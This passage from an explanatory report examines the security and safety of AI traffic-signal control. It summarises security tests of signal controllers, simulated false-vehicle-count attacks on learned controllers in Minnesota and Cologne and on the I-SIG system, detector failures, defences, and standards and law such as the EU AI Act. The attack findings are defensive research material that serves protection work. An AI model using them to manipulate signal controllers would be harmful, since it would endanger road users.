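| Yunex | 6 | 6 | Was preparing a patch without a date and left other risks to customers |
| Cubic | 7 | 4 | Promised fixes in early 2025 |
| **Total** | **34** | **20** | |

The totals count types of weakness, so they are only a rough guide. The study lists 18 separate problems, three of which Q-Free had already fixed in a newer operating system. One listed problem can also cover many flaws. The Q-Free controller first tested had a remote-login program from 2015 with 12 publicly known flaws and a web server with 14 more.

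Cities may keep running flawed software after a vendor has fixed it. Before the tests, the university team could not install Q-Free's newer operating system with the company's files and instructions alone, and needed help from a Q-Free technician. A small town with one signal technician might well have given up and left the old version running.

The sharpest disagreement was with Yunex, which replied that customers were responsible for turning off insecure services or managing the risk. Kourtellis and colleagues objected that equipment should be secure when it arrives, and warned that turning off the feature might not be enough to address the most serious flaw. A city is unlikely to discover that by itself, so this responsibility seems to belong with the manufacturer.

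Technicians at the state's laboratory pointed out that a hurricane can cut the power and bring many people to roadside cabinets, which gives an intruder an opportunity to open one unnoticed. For this reason, they and the team wanted a passcode on the front panel. The technicians also noted that the national communications standard requires an old, insecure version of a management protocol. Ten years after the Michigan test, a manufacturer could still blame the standard with some justification. One proposal was to ask manufacturers for an independent security audit before the state approves their products.

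The team also examined a traffic camera remotely, with the state's permission. The camera accepted a very common password and allowed unencrypted connections by default. Its maker could fix the password problem, and an agency can turn off unencrypted connections itself. Such cameras are separate from the controller, but a city that feeds their images to AI detectors has a reason to protect them too.

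The study shows how an intruder might take over a controller, but not what the lamps would then do. It did not test conflict monitors or cabinets.

### Official warnings

In January 2023 the US cyber defence agency, CISA, published a warning about Econolite's controller software, which is used in the United States and Canada. *Econolite EOS (Update A)* (2023) describes two flaws, the worse rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity. CISA warned that a remote attacker without a password could gain "full control over traffic lights". Version 3.2.23 fixed both flaws, and CISA knew of no public attack tools aimed at them. It advised operators to keep controllers off the public internet, put them behind firewalls, and use secure connections for remote access.

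The score describes the danger to the controller's software and does not account for a separate conflict monitor in the cabinet. "Full control" therefore overstates which signals an intruder could display, though it fairly describes an intruder's power over timing. The newer Econolite version in the Florida study came out after this repair and had three other types of weakness, so a city needs to keep installing updates after it has dealt with one warning.

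Road signs have similar problems. Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *[Control systems] CISA ICS security advisories (AV26-637)* (2026) passes on an American warning about two controllers from Daktronics, an electronic sign maker. It advises operators to apply the recommended measures but does not describe the effects of the vulnerabilities. A message sign can't give conflicting streams of traffic a green light, but it has no conflict monitor, and a lamp test can't show whether its message is true.

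### How far the fail-safe held

On signals in use, the protection against conflicting greens worked at the Michigan T-junction and in the Dutch cycling tests, and reports suggest it also worked in the Dutch radio test. It failed only in the laboratory tests by Ning and colleagues.

This is encouraging for AI control. The intruders in Michigan could change the controller's settings, while a well-designed learned controller can only request a phase. If the monitor can contain a hostile person with that much access, it should contain a badly trained program. The flickering greens are an exception because they require bypassing the controller's normal timing program and commanding the lamps directly. A city can prevent AI software from doing this by leaving a conventional controller in charge of the lamps.

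The evidence is limited, though, because the Michigan team used one live junction, and agencies that invite testers may differ from those that refuse. More tests are on the way. According to *Smart Highways Need Stronger Protection* (gHale, 2026), Georgia Tech researchers began working with Georgia's transport department in December 2025 to secure the networked equipment that its traffic management centre uses.

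### Old equipment and slow repairs

Testers usually got in through ordinary weaknesses. Factory passwords were a problem in Michigan in 2014, in the laboratory tests of 2019 and in at least three manufacturers' controllers in Florida in 2024. The people who altered crosswalk buttons in California in 2025 probably also got in through factory passwords. Attackers have little need for new methods if the equipment stays the same.

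Traffic signals last much longer than office computers. The Dutch radio system will be about 25 years old when the work to replace it is due to finish. Ghena and colleagues cite an earlier study of wireless vehicle detectors, some of which were buried in the road where nobody could update them. Most controllers are easier to reach, but cities often don't update them because they still work. The city in the 2019 tests ran the same outdated operating system on controllers across its network.

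Suppose a city with 750 junctions replaces each controller after 15 years, which means replacing 50 a year. If a flaw can be fixed only with new hardware, two-thirds of the junctions will still have it five years after the fix comes out. A software update could reach all 750 in a few weeks, but only if the city knows which controllers it has, the manufacturer still supports them, and somebody can install the update.

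AI control often adds new software to this old equipment. NoTraffic's device, for example, sends commands to the controller already in the cabinet. An intruder who can command that controller does not need to deceive the AI, because the controller operates the lamps. A city should therefore change the factory passwords, turn on encryption and update the controllers before it pays for tests of the AI model. It should do the same for any fallback equipment, since a compromised controller would also run the stored plan that the city relies on when the AI fails.

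## Simulated attacks on signals that learn from traffic data

Most of the intruders in the security tests commanded signal equipment directly. An attacker can also feed a signal false data without controlling the equipment, as Dutch testers did with working bicycle signals. The evidence on how learned controllers respond to false data comes from simulation. In one simulation, false reports from a single approach tripled the average wait, though the signals never showed a forbidden display. Broken detectors can do just as much damage as an attack.

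### Why false counts cannot change a fixed-time plan

Under fixed-time control, the next phase depends only on the clock. A learned controller picks the phase a with the highest estimated value Q(o, a), where o is the set of reported vehicle counts. If an attacker adds false vehicles δ to these counts, the controller picks the phase with the highest Q(o + δ, a), even though the real queues have not changed.

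At the crossroads described earlier, 9 cars are waiting to go straight on along the main road, 2 to turn left from it, 4 on the side road and none to turn left from the side road. A sensible controller gives a green to the 9 cars. If false reports add 20 cars to the empty turning lane, the controller may instead give that lane a green of at least 7 seconds, plus a clearance interval of 5.1 seconds. A busy lane discharges about one car every 2 seconds, so each main-road lane loses enough time for about six cars to pass. This waste continues for as long as the false reports do. The conflict monitor does not react, because every display is legal.

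Actuated signals have a milder form of this weakness, because a false call can hold a green only up to its maximum before the controller moves to the next phase in rotation. A learned controller that chooses phases freely has no such rotation, so the damage is limited only by whatever maximum green and red times the roadside controller enforces.

### Four junctions in Minnesota

*Cybersecurity of next-generation traffic signal control with CAVs* (Stern and Kiani, 2026) modelled four junctions in Hennepin County, which includes Minneapolis, using the county's peak and off-peak traffic data. (CAVs are connected and automated vehicles, which could report their positions to signals by radio.) Each junction had its own learned controller, which received counts of arriving and departing vehicles and was rewarded for reducing total waiting time. The researchers compared these controllers with a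 fixed-time plan calculated by Webster's method, a standard way of dividing green time according to demand.

The simulated attack added false vehicles to the counts for one randomly chosen phase. The number added was the absolute value of a random draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation 1. The five attack levels ran from μ = 1, which added about 1.2 vehicles on average, to μ = 5, which added about 5. Stern and Kiani ran each level 10 times, along with a case without an attack, over 45 minutes of traffic.

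Without an attack, the learned controller left fewer vehicles stopped than the fixed-time plan did, both off-peak and at the peak. Its performance worsened as the false counts grew, while the fixed-time plan was unaffected. The learned controller deteriorated badly under attack at the peak, when traffic was too heavy for any controller to keep the queues stable. Stern and Kiani present these results as curves of stopped vehicles over time and do not give percentages, so the study shows the direction of the effect better than its size.

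The controller may also have been unusually fragile because it was trained on only about 100 minutes of simulated traffic (10 episodes of 200 steps, at 3 seconds per step). Longer training might have helped it handle abnormal counts.

The comparison with a fixed-time plan also leaves out the adaptive systems that many cities already use. The experiment therefore did not test the claim in *Research probes cyber risks in next-generation traffic signals*, an article from the University of Minnesota's transport research centre (CTS), that learned controllers outperform the best controllers in use today. In the same article, Stern calls fixed-time signals "bulletproof" against cyberattack. This is true for false traffic counts, but the Michigan security team showed that an intruder who can command a controller can change its timing whatever plan it runs.

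Stern and Kiani also tried two ways of combining rewards during training. With global pooling, each controller learned from the results of all the junctions, including distant ones that its choices barely affected. With local pooling, it learned only from its own junction and the immediate neighbours. Local pooling left fewer vehicles stopped, which the researchers attributed to less noise from distant junctions.

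This is weak evidence of protection against attack. The reported comparison covers only μ = 0.11, which would mean about 0.8 false vehicles on average, fewer than in the mildest attack. A local pool also already covers two or three of the corridor's four junctions, so a larger network would be a better test.

### One junction in Cologne

*A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman, 2026) gives much more precise results for a single junction in Cologne. The simulated controller gets its data from vehicles by radio. Every 10 seconds it receives the queue length and the first car's waiting time for each of eight lanes, then picks one of eight conflict-free phases. The controller trained on 100,000 decisions, or about 278 hours of traffic, and did not change during the attacks.

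The attacker could falsify reports from only one approach, and could add cars but not remove them. The limit was 10 false cars per lane in one set of runs and 20 in another.

| Attack | Average wait, up to 10 false cars per lane | Average wait, up to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 s | 5.3 s |
| Random number of false cars | 9.8 s | 16.2 s |
| Always the largest queue allowed | 17.5 s | 28.4 s |
| Guided by a copy of the controller, trained on one approach | 15.4 s | 27.2 s |
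| Guided by a copy trained on the full data | 16.7 s | 26.7 s |

In a separate set of runs, an attacker with full access to the controller's internal workings and a limit of 10 cars caused an average wait of 17.0 seconds. This was no worse than the attack that overstated the queue, which required no knowledge of the controller.

With up to 10 false cars per lane, the average wait fell from 2.2 to 1.7 seconds on the attacker's approach but rose from 3.2 to 14.8 seconds on the other three approaches. The attacker's approach received 66% of the green time, up from 46%. The same false reports could therefore be used to get a quicker trip or to cause a jam.

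The main controller was among the more vulnerable ones. When Saleh and colleagues repeated the attack on five newly trained controllers, average waits rose from 5.4 to 11.9 seconds, with a range of 10.0 to 13.3. All five got worse, so the weakness doesn't depend on one unlucky training run, but 12 seconds is probably a better estimate than 15 for a typical controller. The stronger attack had a larger relative effect in lighter traffic, multiplying the average wait by 7.1 with 20% less traffic and by 3.2 with 20% more.

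A fixed-time plan produced an average wait of 38.9 seconds in the same simulation, so the learned controller did better even with 20 false cars per lane. In Minnesota, false counts erased much of the learned controller's advantage. The fixed-time plan in Cologne was more than seven times worse than the learned controller before the attack, which suggests it was poorly suited to the traffic. A city with well-timed plans would have less to gain from learned control and could lose that gain more easily.

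### Why the reports matter more than the model

The Cologne results suggest that keeping the controller's software confidential would do little to protect a city. If an attacker can only report false cars on one approach, the obvious best strategy is to report as many as possible, and studying the neural network would not improve on it.

Knowing the controller's internals helped an attacker only when Saleh and colleagues removed the limits on what the attacker could falsify. An attacker who knew the internals and could change any reported number in either direction raised the average wait to about 56 seconds, but this would require falsifying data from the whole junction. Limiting what any one source can report therefore protects the junction more than keeping the controller's internals secret.

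Authentication is one such limit. A single transmitter can report a whole queue of false cars to a signal that accepts messages without checking who sent them. If every vehicle must sign its messages with its own credential, an attacker needs 20 credentials to fake 20 cars, unless they take over the device that totals the reports for an approach. Saleh and colleagues do not claim that one authenticated vehicle could pose as many.

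But as with the Dutch cycling apps, a message with a valid signature can still be false. A University of Michigan team had already shown how much harm one car with a valid credential could do.

### One connected car, 2018

*Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2018) examines I-SIG, a signal system sponsored by the US Department of Transportation. Unlike the Minnesota and Cologne controllers, I-SIG does not learn. It uses reports from connected vehicles to calculate the signal plan with the least total delay. In earlier field tests at junctions in Arizona and California, it cut delay by 26.6%.

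The researchers fed I-SIG simulated traffic and allowed one car to send false positions and speeds in messages that they assumed carried valid signatures. They tried every false report available to the car on 873 snapshots of traffic. The most damaging report increased delay in 99.9% of the snapshots, and the increase reached 68.1%. If delay without I-SIG were 100, I-SIG would reduce it to 73.4 and the attack would raise it to 123.4 (73.4 × 1.681), which is 23.4% more than without the system.

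One late car among more than a hundred had a surprisingly large effect on a plan meant to minimise total delay. The roadside computer had only a few seconds to calculate each plan, so the developers limited how far ahead it looked, and each phase appeared only once. The system therefore tried to serve every reported vehicle in that single green, including one that would arrive very late, which made everyone else wait. Planning further ahead reduced the problem because the late car could wait for a later green.

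I-SIG had a second weakness during the decades when only some cars would send messages. It estimated the number of unseen cars by assuming that a queue filled the road back to the last stopped car that reported its position. At 6.56 metres per car, one false report 200 metres from the stop line could add about 30 nonexistent cars to the estimate.

The team also filmed a real junction for an hour, counted the traffic and reproduced it in the simulator. The attack made queues in the turning lanes spill over and block whole approaches. During the jam, 22% of vehicles took more than 7 minutes to make a trip that normally took half a minute.

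I-SIG's weaknesses came from particular design choices, so they do not apply directly to a learned controller. But the study shows that authentication alone can't prevent false data, and that an attack can make traffic worse than it would be without a responsive system. It also shows the value of letting outsiders examine the software, because the flaw was in the planning method, and a test of passwords and network connections would have missed it.

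### Broken detectors and short camera range

A failed detector can mislead a controller as badly as an attacker can. Al Rafi and colleagues modelled a failed detector as one that always reports an empty lane, so a controller that relies on it may never give the cars waiting there a green light. They cite a field study that followed 2,263 motorway loop detectors for seven months. A quarter of the detectors never sent any data, and the others lost an average of 29% of their readings.

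In the simulations, each lane detector had a fixed chance of failing for a whole hour. The fixed-time plan used 30-second phases and no traffic data. The comparison below is for one type of learned controller, trained with working detectors.

| Chance that each detector fails | Road networks, out of 10, where the learned controller gave shorter trips than the fixed-time plan |
|---|---|
| 5% | 9 |
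| 20% | 7 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 70% | 1 |

Learned control can therefore tolerate a few dead detectors, but not widespread failures like those in Cebu City. In the worst cases, it performed far worse than a fixed-time plan. At one junction modelled on Bullhead City, Arizona, 53 vehicles got through in an hour when the chance of detector failure was 50%, compared with 1,348 when it was 5%. At 50%, the average trip took 2,499 seconds, compared with 183 under the fixed-time plan.

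Each figure comes from one training run, and some look noisy. On a three-junction network modelled on Cologne, for example, trips took longer when 5% of detectors were likely to fail than when 50% were. The trend across ten networks is more reliable than any single result.

Short detector range typically did more damage than failed detectors. The learned controllers in the simulation had trained with a view of the whole approach. When detectors could see only the last 20 metres before the stop line, the fixed-time plan gave shorter trips on seven of the ten networks. Gurugram's cameras have about the same range. A city should therefore ask whether a product was trained with the same detector range as its own cameras.

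Detectors that work but miss some vehicles are a milder problem. *Stability-Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneity-Aware Composite Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control* (2026) tested this on a controller that compares queues by a fixed rule. With faulty detection on 30% of lanes, the controller's average delay rose from 193.5 to 220.5 seconds as the share of vehicles missed on those lanes rose from 10% to 50%. The study's own controller, which also used data from connected vehicles, was much less sensitive. This second source of data helps when detectors fail, but the attackers in Cologne and Michigan falsified the same kind of data.

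### Training for bad data and unfamiliar traffic

One defence is to train the controller on faulty data so that it learns to handle it. *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (2025) describes an early example in which Rodrigues and Azevedo (2019) simulated sensor failures at one junction and used historical traffic patterns, among other methods, to make the controller more resilient.

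Al Rafi and colleagues found that training controllers with random noise, detector failures and limits on detector range can make them perform worse. With detector range limited to 20 metres, this training cut the average trip time at a junction modelled on Tempe, Arizona, from 665 to 158 seconds, but raised it at one in Ingolstadt, Germany, from 38 to 132 seconds.

The results for failed detectors were just as mixed. With a 50% chance of failure, training with detector failures cut the average trip at the Bullhead City junction from 2,499 to 735 seconds, still four times as long as under the fixed-time plan. At the Tempe junction, it made trips three times longer. The training had used failure rates of only 10–30%, which may partly explain the poor results. A vendor's statement that it trained a product for sensor faults is therefore little help to a city unless the vendor also tested the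 product on that city's own junctions.

Training on varied traffic patterns seems to prepare a controller better for unfamiliar demand, such as the traffic after a football match or during a diversion. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* tested controllers at one simulated junction, varying where drivers came from and went. A controller trained on one pattern did well on similar patterns but worse on very different ones. A controller trained on several patterns outperformed well-tuned actuated control, even on patterns unlike any in its training. The study used accurate traffic data and left sensor failures to future work.

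*A Distributionally Robust Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Intelligent Intersection Control* (2026) takes this further by choosing difficult demand patterns more often during training. It notes that earlier work on robust signal control mostly dealt with sensor noise and other data errors, not changes in demand. Training for one does not guarantee protection from the other, and a real city will often have both at once.

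### Repairing corrupted data

Another approach repairs the controller's input without changing the controller. In *MDRC*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model on traffic data from several cities. This type of neural network learns to turn noisy data back into clean data. When traffic counts are flagged as suspect, the model estimates the true counts from the remaining data and recent history, then passes them to the controller.

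They tested it in simulation with three controllers, two learned and one rule-based, on five sets of traffic data from Jinan and Hangzhou. In the sensor-loss tests, each junction lost the detectors on either one side or two. Comparing their results with a fixed-time plan gives a clear picture:

| Detectors lost | Cases, out of 15, that beat fixed-time control without repair | Cases that beat it with repair |
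|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10 | 15 |
| 50% | 0 | 9 |

Repair helped a lot when a quarter of the detectors failed. When half failed, every controller without repair did worse than the fixed-time plan, as did six of the 15 cases with repair. A fixed-time plan is therefore the safer choice once enough detectors fail.

The method also helped against deliberately false counts. In one Hangzhou test with strong random noise, the average trip took 971 seconds with a learned controller and no repair, 427 with repair and 496 with the fixed-time plan. Across the noise and attack tests, trips were 6.8% shorter on average than with RobustLight, a 2025 method from some of the same researchers, but RobustLight did better in some attacks designed around the controller's own choices.

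Li and colleagues also tested their model on an hour of measurements from real roadside detectors. They hid half of the channels, and the model recovered much of the missing pattern. They then ran a chain of roadside radars, computers and a commercial signal controller for just over nine hours. It produced a valid decision in 99.79% of cycles and never recommended a phase outside the signal plan. This run tested reliability and speed but not resistance to attack, and the researchers timed the repair model separately.

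The method's largest gap is that it relies on another system to detect wrong counts. In the attack tests, Li and colleagues applied the repair directly to corrupted data. On the street, the method would not repair data from a missed attack, and a false alarm would cause it to replace good counts with estimates.

### Checking reports against other evidence

Saleh and colleagues suggest starting detection with simple checks on whether a queue is growing faster than is physically possible and whether the approaches are consistent with one another. At 1,800 cars an hour, a lane can gain at most about 5 cars in 10 seconds, so a sudden report of 20 more must be wrong. A false queue that grew more slowly would pass this check, so the researchers say any defence needs testing against an attacker who adapts to it. They have not yet tested theirs.

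A better check compares vehicle messages with data from sensors that the city controls. Chen and colleagues recommended this in 2018, along with more robust estimates of unseen cars and faster roadside computers. Shen, Wan and colleagues developed the idea in *Detecting Data Spoofing in Connected Vehicle based Intelligent Traffic Signal Control* by combining roadside sensors with traffic invariants, which are relationships that real traffic always satisfies.

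Checking radio reports against camera footage would stop an attacker from inventing a queue on an empty road but not from exaggerating a real one. Al Rafi and colleagues put the reach of video detection at roughly 60 metres, or about eight queued cars. If the radio reports indicate 20 cars and the camera shows an empty lane, the reports are clearly false. If eight real cars fill the camera's view, the camera can't show whether another 12 are waiting behind them.

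Neighbouring junctions could fill part of the gap, since most of the cars reaching one junction have just left another. Stern told CTS that junctions could share counts, look for inconsistencies and average the results. CTS notes that the Minnesota simulation did not include this, as it shared rewards during training but not vehicle counts during operation. Averaging could spread a false count to neighbouring junctions, so a system should probably discard a suspect count before averaging the rest.

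Each check takes effort to maintain because cameras drift and roadworks change the routes between junctions. Staff will switch off a check that raises too many false alarms. Cities with failing detectors would need to repair them before using them to verify anything else.

### From one junction to a city

The false-data studies each cover one to four junctions, so they do not show whether queues at one junction would spread through a city. *Implications of traffic signal cybersecurity on potential deliberate traffic disruptions* (Perrine, Levin and colleagues, 2019) estimates the network-wide effects of a different attack. It models the morning peak in downtown Austin, Texas, with about 63,000 trips, and turns selected signals into four-way stops to represent junctions in flash mode.

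Disabling the 26 busiest signals multiplied total delay by 4.3, according to the paper's summary, although its cost figures suggest that total travel time, not delay, rose by that factor. An attacker who chose signals to affect as many different drivers as possible could do similar damage by disabling only seven. At $14 per hour of travel, either attack would cost drivers more than $700,000 in one morning. Protecting the busiest signals helped only if the attacker didn't know which ones were protected, because an attacker who knew would disable the next busiest instead.

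These numbers are probably too high for a real city, because the simulated drivers kept to their usual routes, nobody cancelled a trip, and no technician repaired a signal during the peak. The results apply more to an intruder who trips conflict monitors across a network than to one who sends false traffic counts. Perrine and colleagues expected sensor tampering to be less severe than signal outages, but did not simulate tampering.

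### What simulations cannot show

None of these attack studies measures crashes. Stern and Kiani plausibly suggest that delays could irritate drivers and make them more likely to crash, but their model counts stopped vehicles. The nearest substitute is a count of near-collisions, which Al Rafi and colleagues used as one of several objectives for a controller. That count depends on how simulated drivers behave, and real drivers may behave differently, for example by crossing on red after waiting several minutes.

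Saleh and colleagues report an average wait of 14.8 seconds on the other approaches in Cologne, but not the longest waits, so the average could include a few drivers who waited several minutes. A maximum red time in the roadside controller would protect those drivers even if the false reports continued.

Real drivers would also take side streets or turn round, which might relieve the junction under attack and overload another.

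The simulations are even weaker evidence about products on sale. I-SIG had run at real junctions, but the controllers in Minnesota and Cologne were research software. A commercial system may reject impossible queues or combine several sensors, or it may have weaknesses that the research versions lack. Stern and Kiani call vehicle connectivity and automation "still somewhat speculative". Few signals today depend on messages from cars, and an attacker would need another way to falsify counts from a road loop or a camera.

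A useful next test would connect a commercial AI system to a real controller and conflict monitor on a laboratory bench, then feed it false counts and simulate detector failures. Testers could measure how long vehicles on each approach waited, whether the system detected the bad data and whether the lamps ever showed a forbidden display. A city could require this test before buying a system.

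## Standards, tests and laws that ask for proof of safety

Assurance is the engineering term for the tests, standards and documented arguments that justify trusting a system to be safe. Traffic signals have a lot of assurance for their lamps and cabinets and a growing amount for their network security, but very little for the software that picks the next green. A city could learn a good deal about an AI signal system from a bench test with false counts and dead detectors, but hardly any rules require vendors to run one. A European law demands more assurance, but gives cities with existing systems until 2030 to comply.

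### A required reliability for each safety function

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic equipment that protects people, such as the emergency shutdown in a chemical plant. An engineer who follows it lists the hazards, decides which safety functions will prevent them, sets a required reliability for each function and collects evidence that the equipment achieves it. The standard defines four grades of required reliability, called safety integrity levels (SIL).

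| Level | Chance of failing when needed, for a function that rarely acts | Dangerous failures per hour, for a function that works continuously |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1–10% | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 2 | 0.1–1% | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 0.01–0.1% | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 0.001–0.01% | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

A conflict monitor rarely has to act, so a dangerous fault in it can stay hidden until someone tests it. If such a fault develops once in 100 years on average and a technician tests the monitor every year, the fault stays hidden for six months on average. The monitor is then unable to work 0.5% of the time, which falls within SIL 2. With a test only every five years, the figure rises to 2.5% and the same monitor drops to SIL 1.

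Suppose that once every 20 years at each junction, a cabinet fault would cause conflicting greens unless the monitor prevented them. A city with 1,000 junctions would have 50 such events a year, and its monitors, tested yearly, would miss one about every four years. If new timing software made the events ten times as common, the monitors would miss two or three a year. The city therefore also needs a roadside controller that rejects bad requests, so that the monitor seldom has to act.

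The method in IEC 61508 fits a learned controller badly. Software doesn't wear out, so the standard relies on evidence of how people built it, including written requirements, reviewed code and tests that trace back to each requirement. Nobody writes a requirement for each choice a neural network makes. The 2010 edition also lists AI fault correction as not recommended for functions at SIL 2 and above.

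Operating signals on the street would fill this gap slowly. Because timing software runs continuously, even SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level, requires less than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. To show that with 95% confidence, a city needs about 300,000 hours, or 34 signal-years, without a dangerous failure. Brisbane's pilot would provide about half of that, and the city would arguably have to start counting again after a substantial update to the model.

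### The European standard for signal controllers

CEN's *Traffic signal controllers* (2017), or EN 12675, applies functional safety to traffic signals. CEN is the European standards committee, and its rules required members in 34 countries to adopt the standard. The Serbian catalogue, ISS's *Traffic signal controllers* (2017), lists it as confirmed in July 2024.

CEN names four hazards: a missing red, a green for conflicting traffic, a wrong sequence and wrong timing. After a major fault, the signals must switch to flashing yellow or turn off. Each country decides which faults count as major and which classes of requirement apply, so a product that meets one country's requirements may not meet another's. A companion standard, EN 50556, contains the test methods and, according to BSI's *Road Traffic Signal Systems*, also covers development, installation and maintenance.

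Little of this applies to the choice of the next phase. The requirements cover conflicting signals, missing signals, sequences and "safety timings", which are settings that can affect safety if they are wrong. A side road that waits ten minutes on red breaks none of them if every yellow and all-red is the right length. The clause on faults in external inputs would naturally cover dead detectors, but a working input can still carry a false count. The list of hazards is open-ended, so a country or a buyer could add "a red that never ends" without waiting for a new edition.

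The European standards body CEN defines a signal controller as the equipment that both drives and monitors the signals, whereas an American cabinet has a separate monitor. A European city that relies on an independent check of AI control therefore has to ask the manufacturer how separate the two functions are inside the controller.

### Security standards and purchasing specifications

A failure rate means little against an attacker, who can choose the moment, so security standards grade the attacker instead. IEC 62443, the main international series for industrial control systems, has owners divide a system into zones, list the connections between them and give each zone a security level:

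- Level 1 protects against casual or accidental misuse.
- Level 2 protects against a deliberate intruder with simple tools and general skills.
- Level 3 protects against an intruder who knows this kind of control system.
- Level 4 protects against an intruder who also has large resources, such as a state.

The people who changed the Californian crosswalk recordings probably needed no more than level 2 skills. The Los Angeles engineers would have been at level 3 or above, because they ran the system they attacked. An AI product often adds a zone, such as the vendor's cloud servers, and at least one connection. If the city protects its control room to level 3 but accepts level 1 from the vendor, an intruder can get in through the vendor.

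In the United States, many agencies start from the cybersecurity framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It groups the work into six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Kourtellis and colleagues reviewed both a version for transport systems, which turns these functions into specific controls, and work on securing the American controller standards. They then wrote specifications for Florida covering authentication, account access, other network services and general security.

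Florida's technicians can check a controller against the specifications with the same six tests that the researchers ran on the manufacturers' controllers. The tests are more useful to a buyer than a general framework because they give a pass or fail result. The researchers left tests of the controller's logs and physical security for later.

All six tests concern access to the controller or its ability to withstand an attack. None checks whether traffic data are true or what timing software does with false data, so a controller could pass them all and still hold a green light for an empty lane.

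### Official advice on AI in control systems

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* is the official advice that comes closest to AI signal control. CISA published it on 3 December 2025 with the NSA, the FBI and the cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Operational technology means computers that act on physical equipment. The guidance mentions systems that automate vehicle traffic among those that can hurt people.

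CISA advises owners to first ask whether an established technology would meet their needs. For a city, this means comparing the AI with well-tuned actuated or adaptive control, since almost any system looks good compared with an old fixed plan. Testing should start on equipment built for tests, then move to realistic equipment with real hardware attached, and only then to the street. Owners should also log the AI's inputs and outputs and set thresholds at which the system returns to conventional control.

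The guidance states that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. The Chinese deployment of Traffic-R1 seems compatible with this advice for routine traffic, because experts approve each plan before it runs.

CISA also tells owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without "a human in the loop", which is harder to apply to signals. A learned controller that chooses every 4 seconds makes 900 choices an hour, so 100 such junctions make 90,000, too many for a control room to approve one by one. A more workable option in the guidance is to use safety thresholds and readings from other sensors to decide when a person must step in. For example, a city could call an operator when a queue passes a set length or when cameras and road loops give conflicting readings.

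The most practical part for a city may be the advice on contracts, because a buyer can insist on these terms without a new law:

| Contract term | Why it matters for signals |
|---|---|
| The vendor lists the software components in the product and explains how it uses AI | The city can check whether a newly discovered flaw affects its junctions |
| The vendor reports any sign that the AI can act wrongly | A fault in one city becomes a warning to the others |
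| The product can work without a constant internet connection | A lost link does not stop the junction |
| The operator controls when AI features are on or off | Staff can return to the stored plan without asking the vendor |
| The contract limits how the vendor may use the city's data | The vendor can't train on traffic data without permission |

CISA acknowledges that AI may not meet the strict safety certification used for infrastructure, and that most international AI standards suit office computing better than industrial control. Its advice is voluntary and sets no figures for how reliable the AI must be or how quickly it must switch to a fallback.

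### What the EU AI Act requires of traffic lights

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places its strictest requirements, short of a ban, on "high-risk" systems. These include AI used as a safety component in the management and operation of road traffic. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), released for consultation on 19 May, include traffic examples.

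| AI system | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Monitors traffic and adjusts the lights | Yes |
| Communicates with road users and gives some of them priority at signals | Yes |
| Analyses traffic flow without triggering any change | No |
| Predicts maintenance needs as one of several precautions | No |

On this reading, a learned controller is high-risk, while advice like Green Light's probably isn't. Adding a supervisor to a learned controller doesn't change its class, because the classification depends on the system's purpose. A vendor can't avoid the high-risk class by splitting the product into a camera model, a forecasting model and a phase picker, since the Commission would assess the combination as one system. Older adaptive software might fall outside the Act if it uses only rules that engineers wrote by hand, even though it has the same control over the lights.

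However, the software is high-risk only if its operator is a "critical entity", an organisation that a member state has formally identified as essential under a separate law on resilience. The draft leaves out public bodies for which traffic management is not an essential part of their work, which may exclude many small towns. The same product could therefore be high-risk in a capital city and unregulated in a nearby town. The vendor may not know which applies, because a critical entity need not reveal its status.

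For high-risk systems, the EU AI Act requires risk management, good data, documentation, logs, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Articles 14 and 15 matter most for traffic signals. Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves oddly, overrule it and stop it, though operators may not manage this in practice. Article 15 requires resilience to faults and deliberate manipulation, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as one way to achieve it. For a learned controller, that should mean evidence of how it performs when detectors fail or report false counts.

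Among the listed uses, the approval system for independent assessors covers only biometric systems. The vendor of a traffic system therefore assesses its own system, and nobody outside the company has to check that evidence in advance.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted by the European Union on 8 July, also postponed the duties for these systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, citing late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. A system already on the market by then needs to comply only if its design changes significantly, but providers and public authorities must bring systems meant for public authorities into compliance by 2 August 2030 regardless. The grace period covers a whole type and model, so a vendor who sells one unit before December 2027 can go on selling identical ones. It is unclear whether retraining on new traffic data counts as a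 significant design change, which matters for software that vendors expect to keep retraining.

### Whether timing software behind a monitor is a safety component

Under the Act, a component is a safety component if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them, whatever its purpose. A learned controller trained to shorten queues doesn't obviously meet the first test.

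Under the July amendment, software used solely for non-safety aspects of performance or efficiency is no longer a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), an analysis by an Irish law firm, gives a comparable example about household products from the Commission's draft. Software that makes a gas appliance burn more efficiently still counts as a safety component, because its failure could produce carbon monoxide or cause an explosion or a fire.

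A vendor could argue that failed timing software endangers nobody if an independent monitor backs it up. The draft partly supports this, since it tells assessors to consider whether a backup could prevent the harm. This would be a good defence if the only harm were a crash caused by conflicting greens.

The monitor is a weak defence against the other harms, because it won't stop a yellow trap, a short pedestrian crossing time or a queue across a railway line. In its example of networked signals, the European Commission lists gridlock, blocked ambulances and more accidents at busy junctions among the results of a malfunction. European signals already need conflict protection under EN 12675, so if that alone were enough to keep a system out of the high-risk class, the Commission's example of AI that adjusts traffic lights would cover almost no systems.

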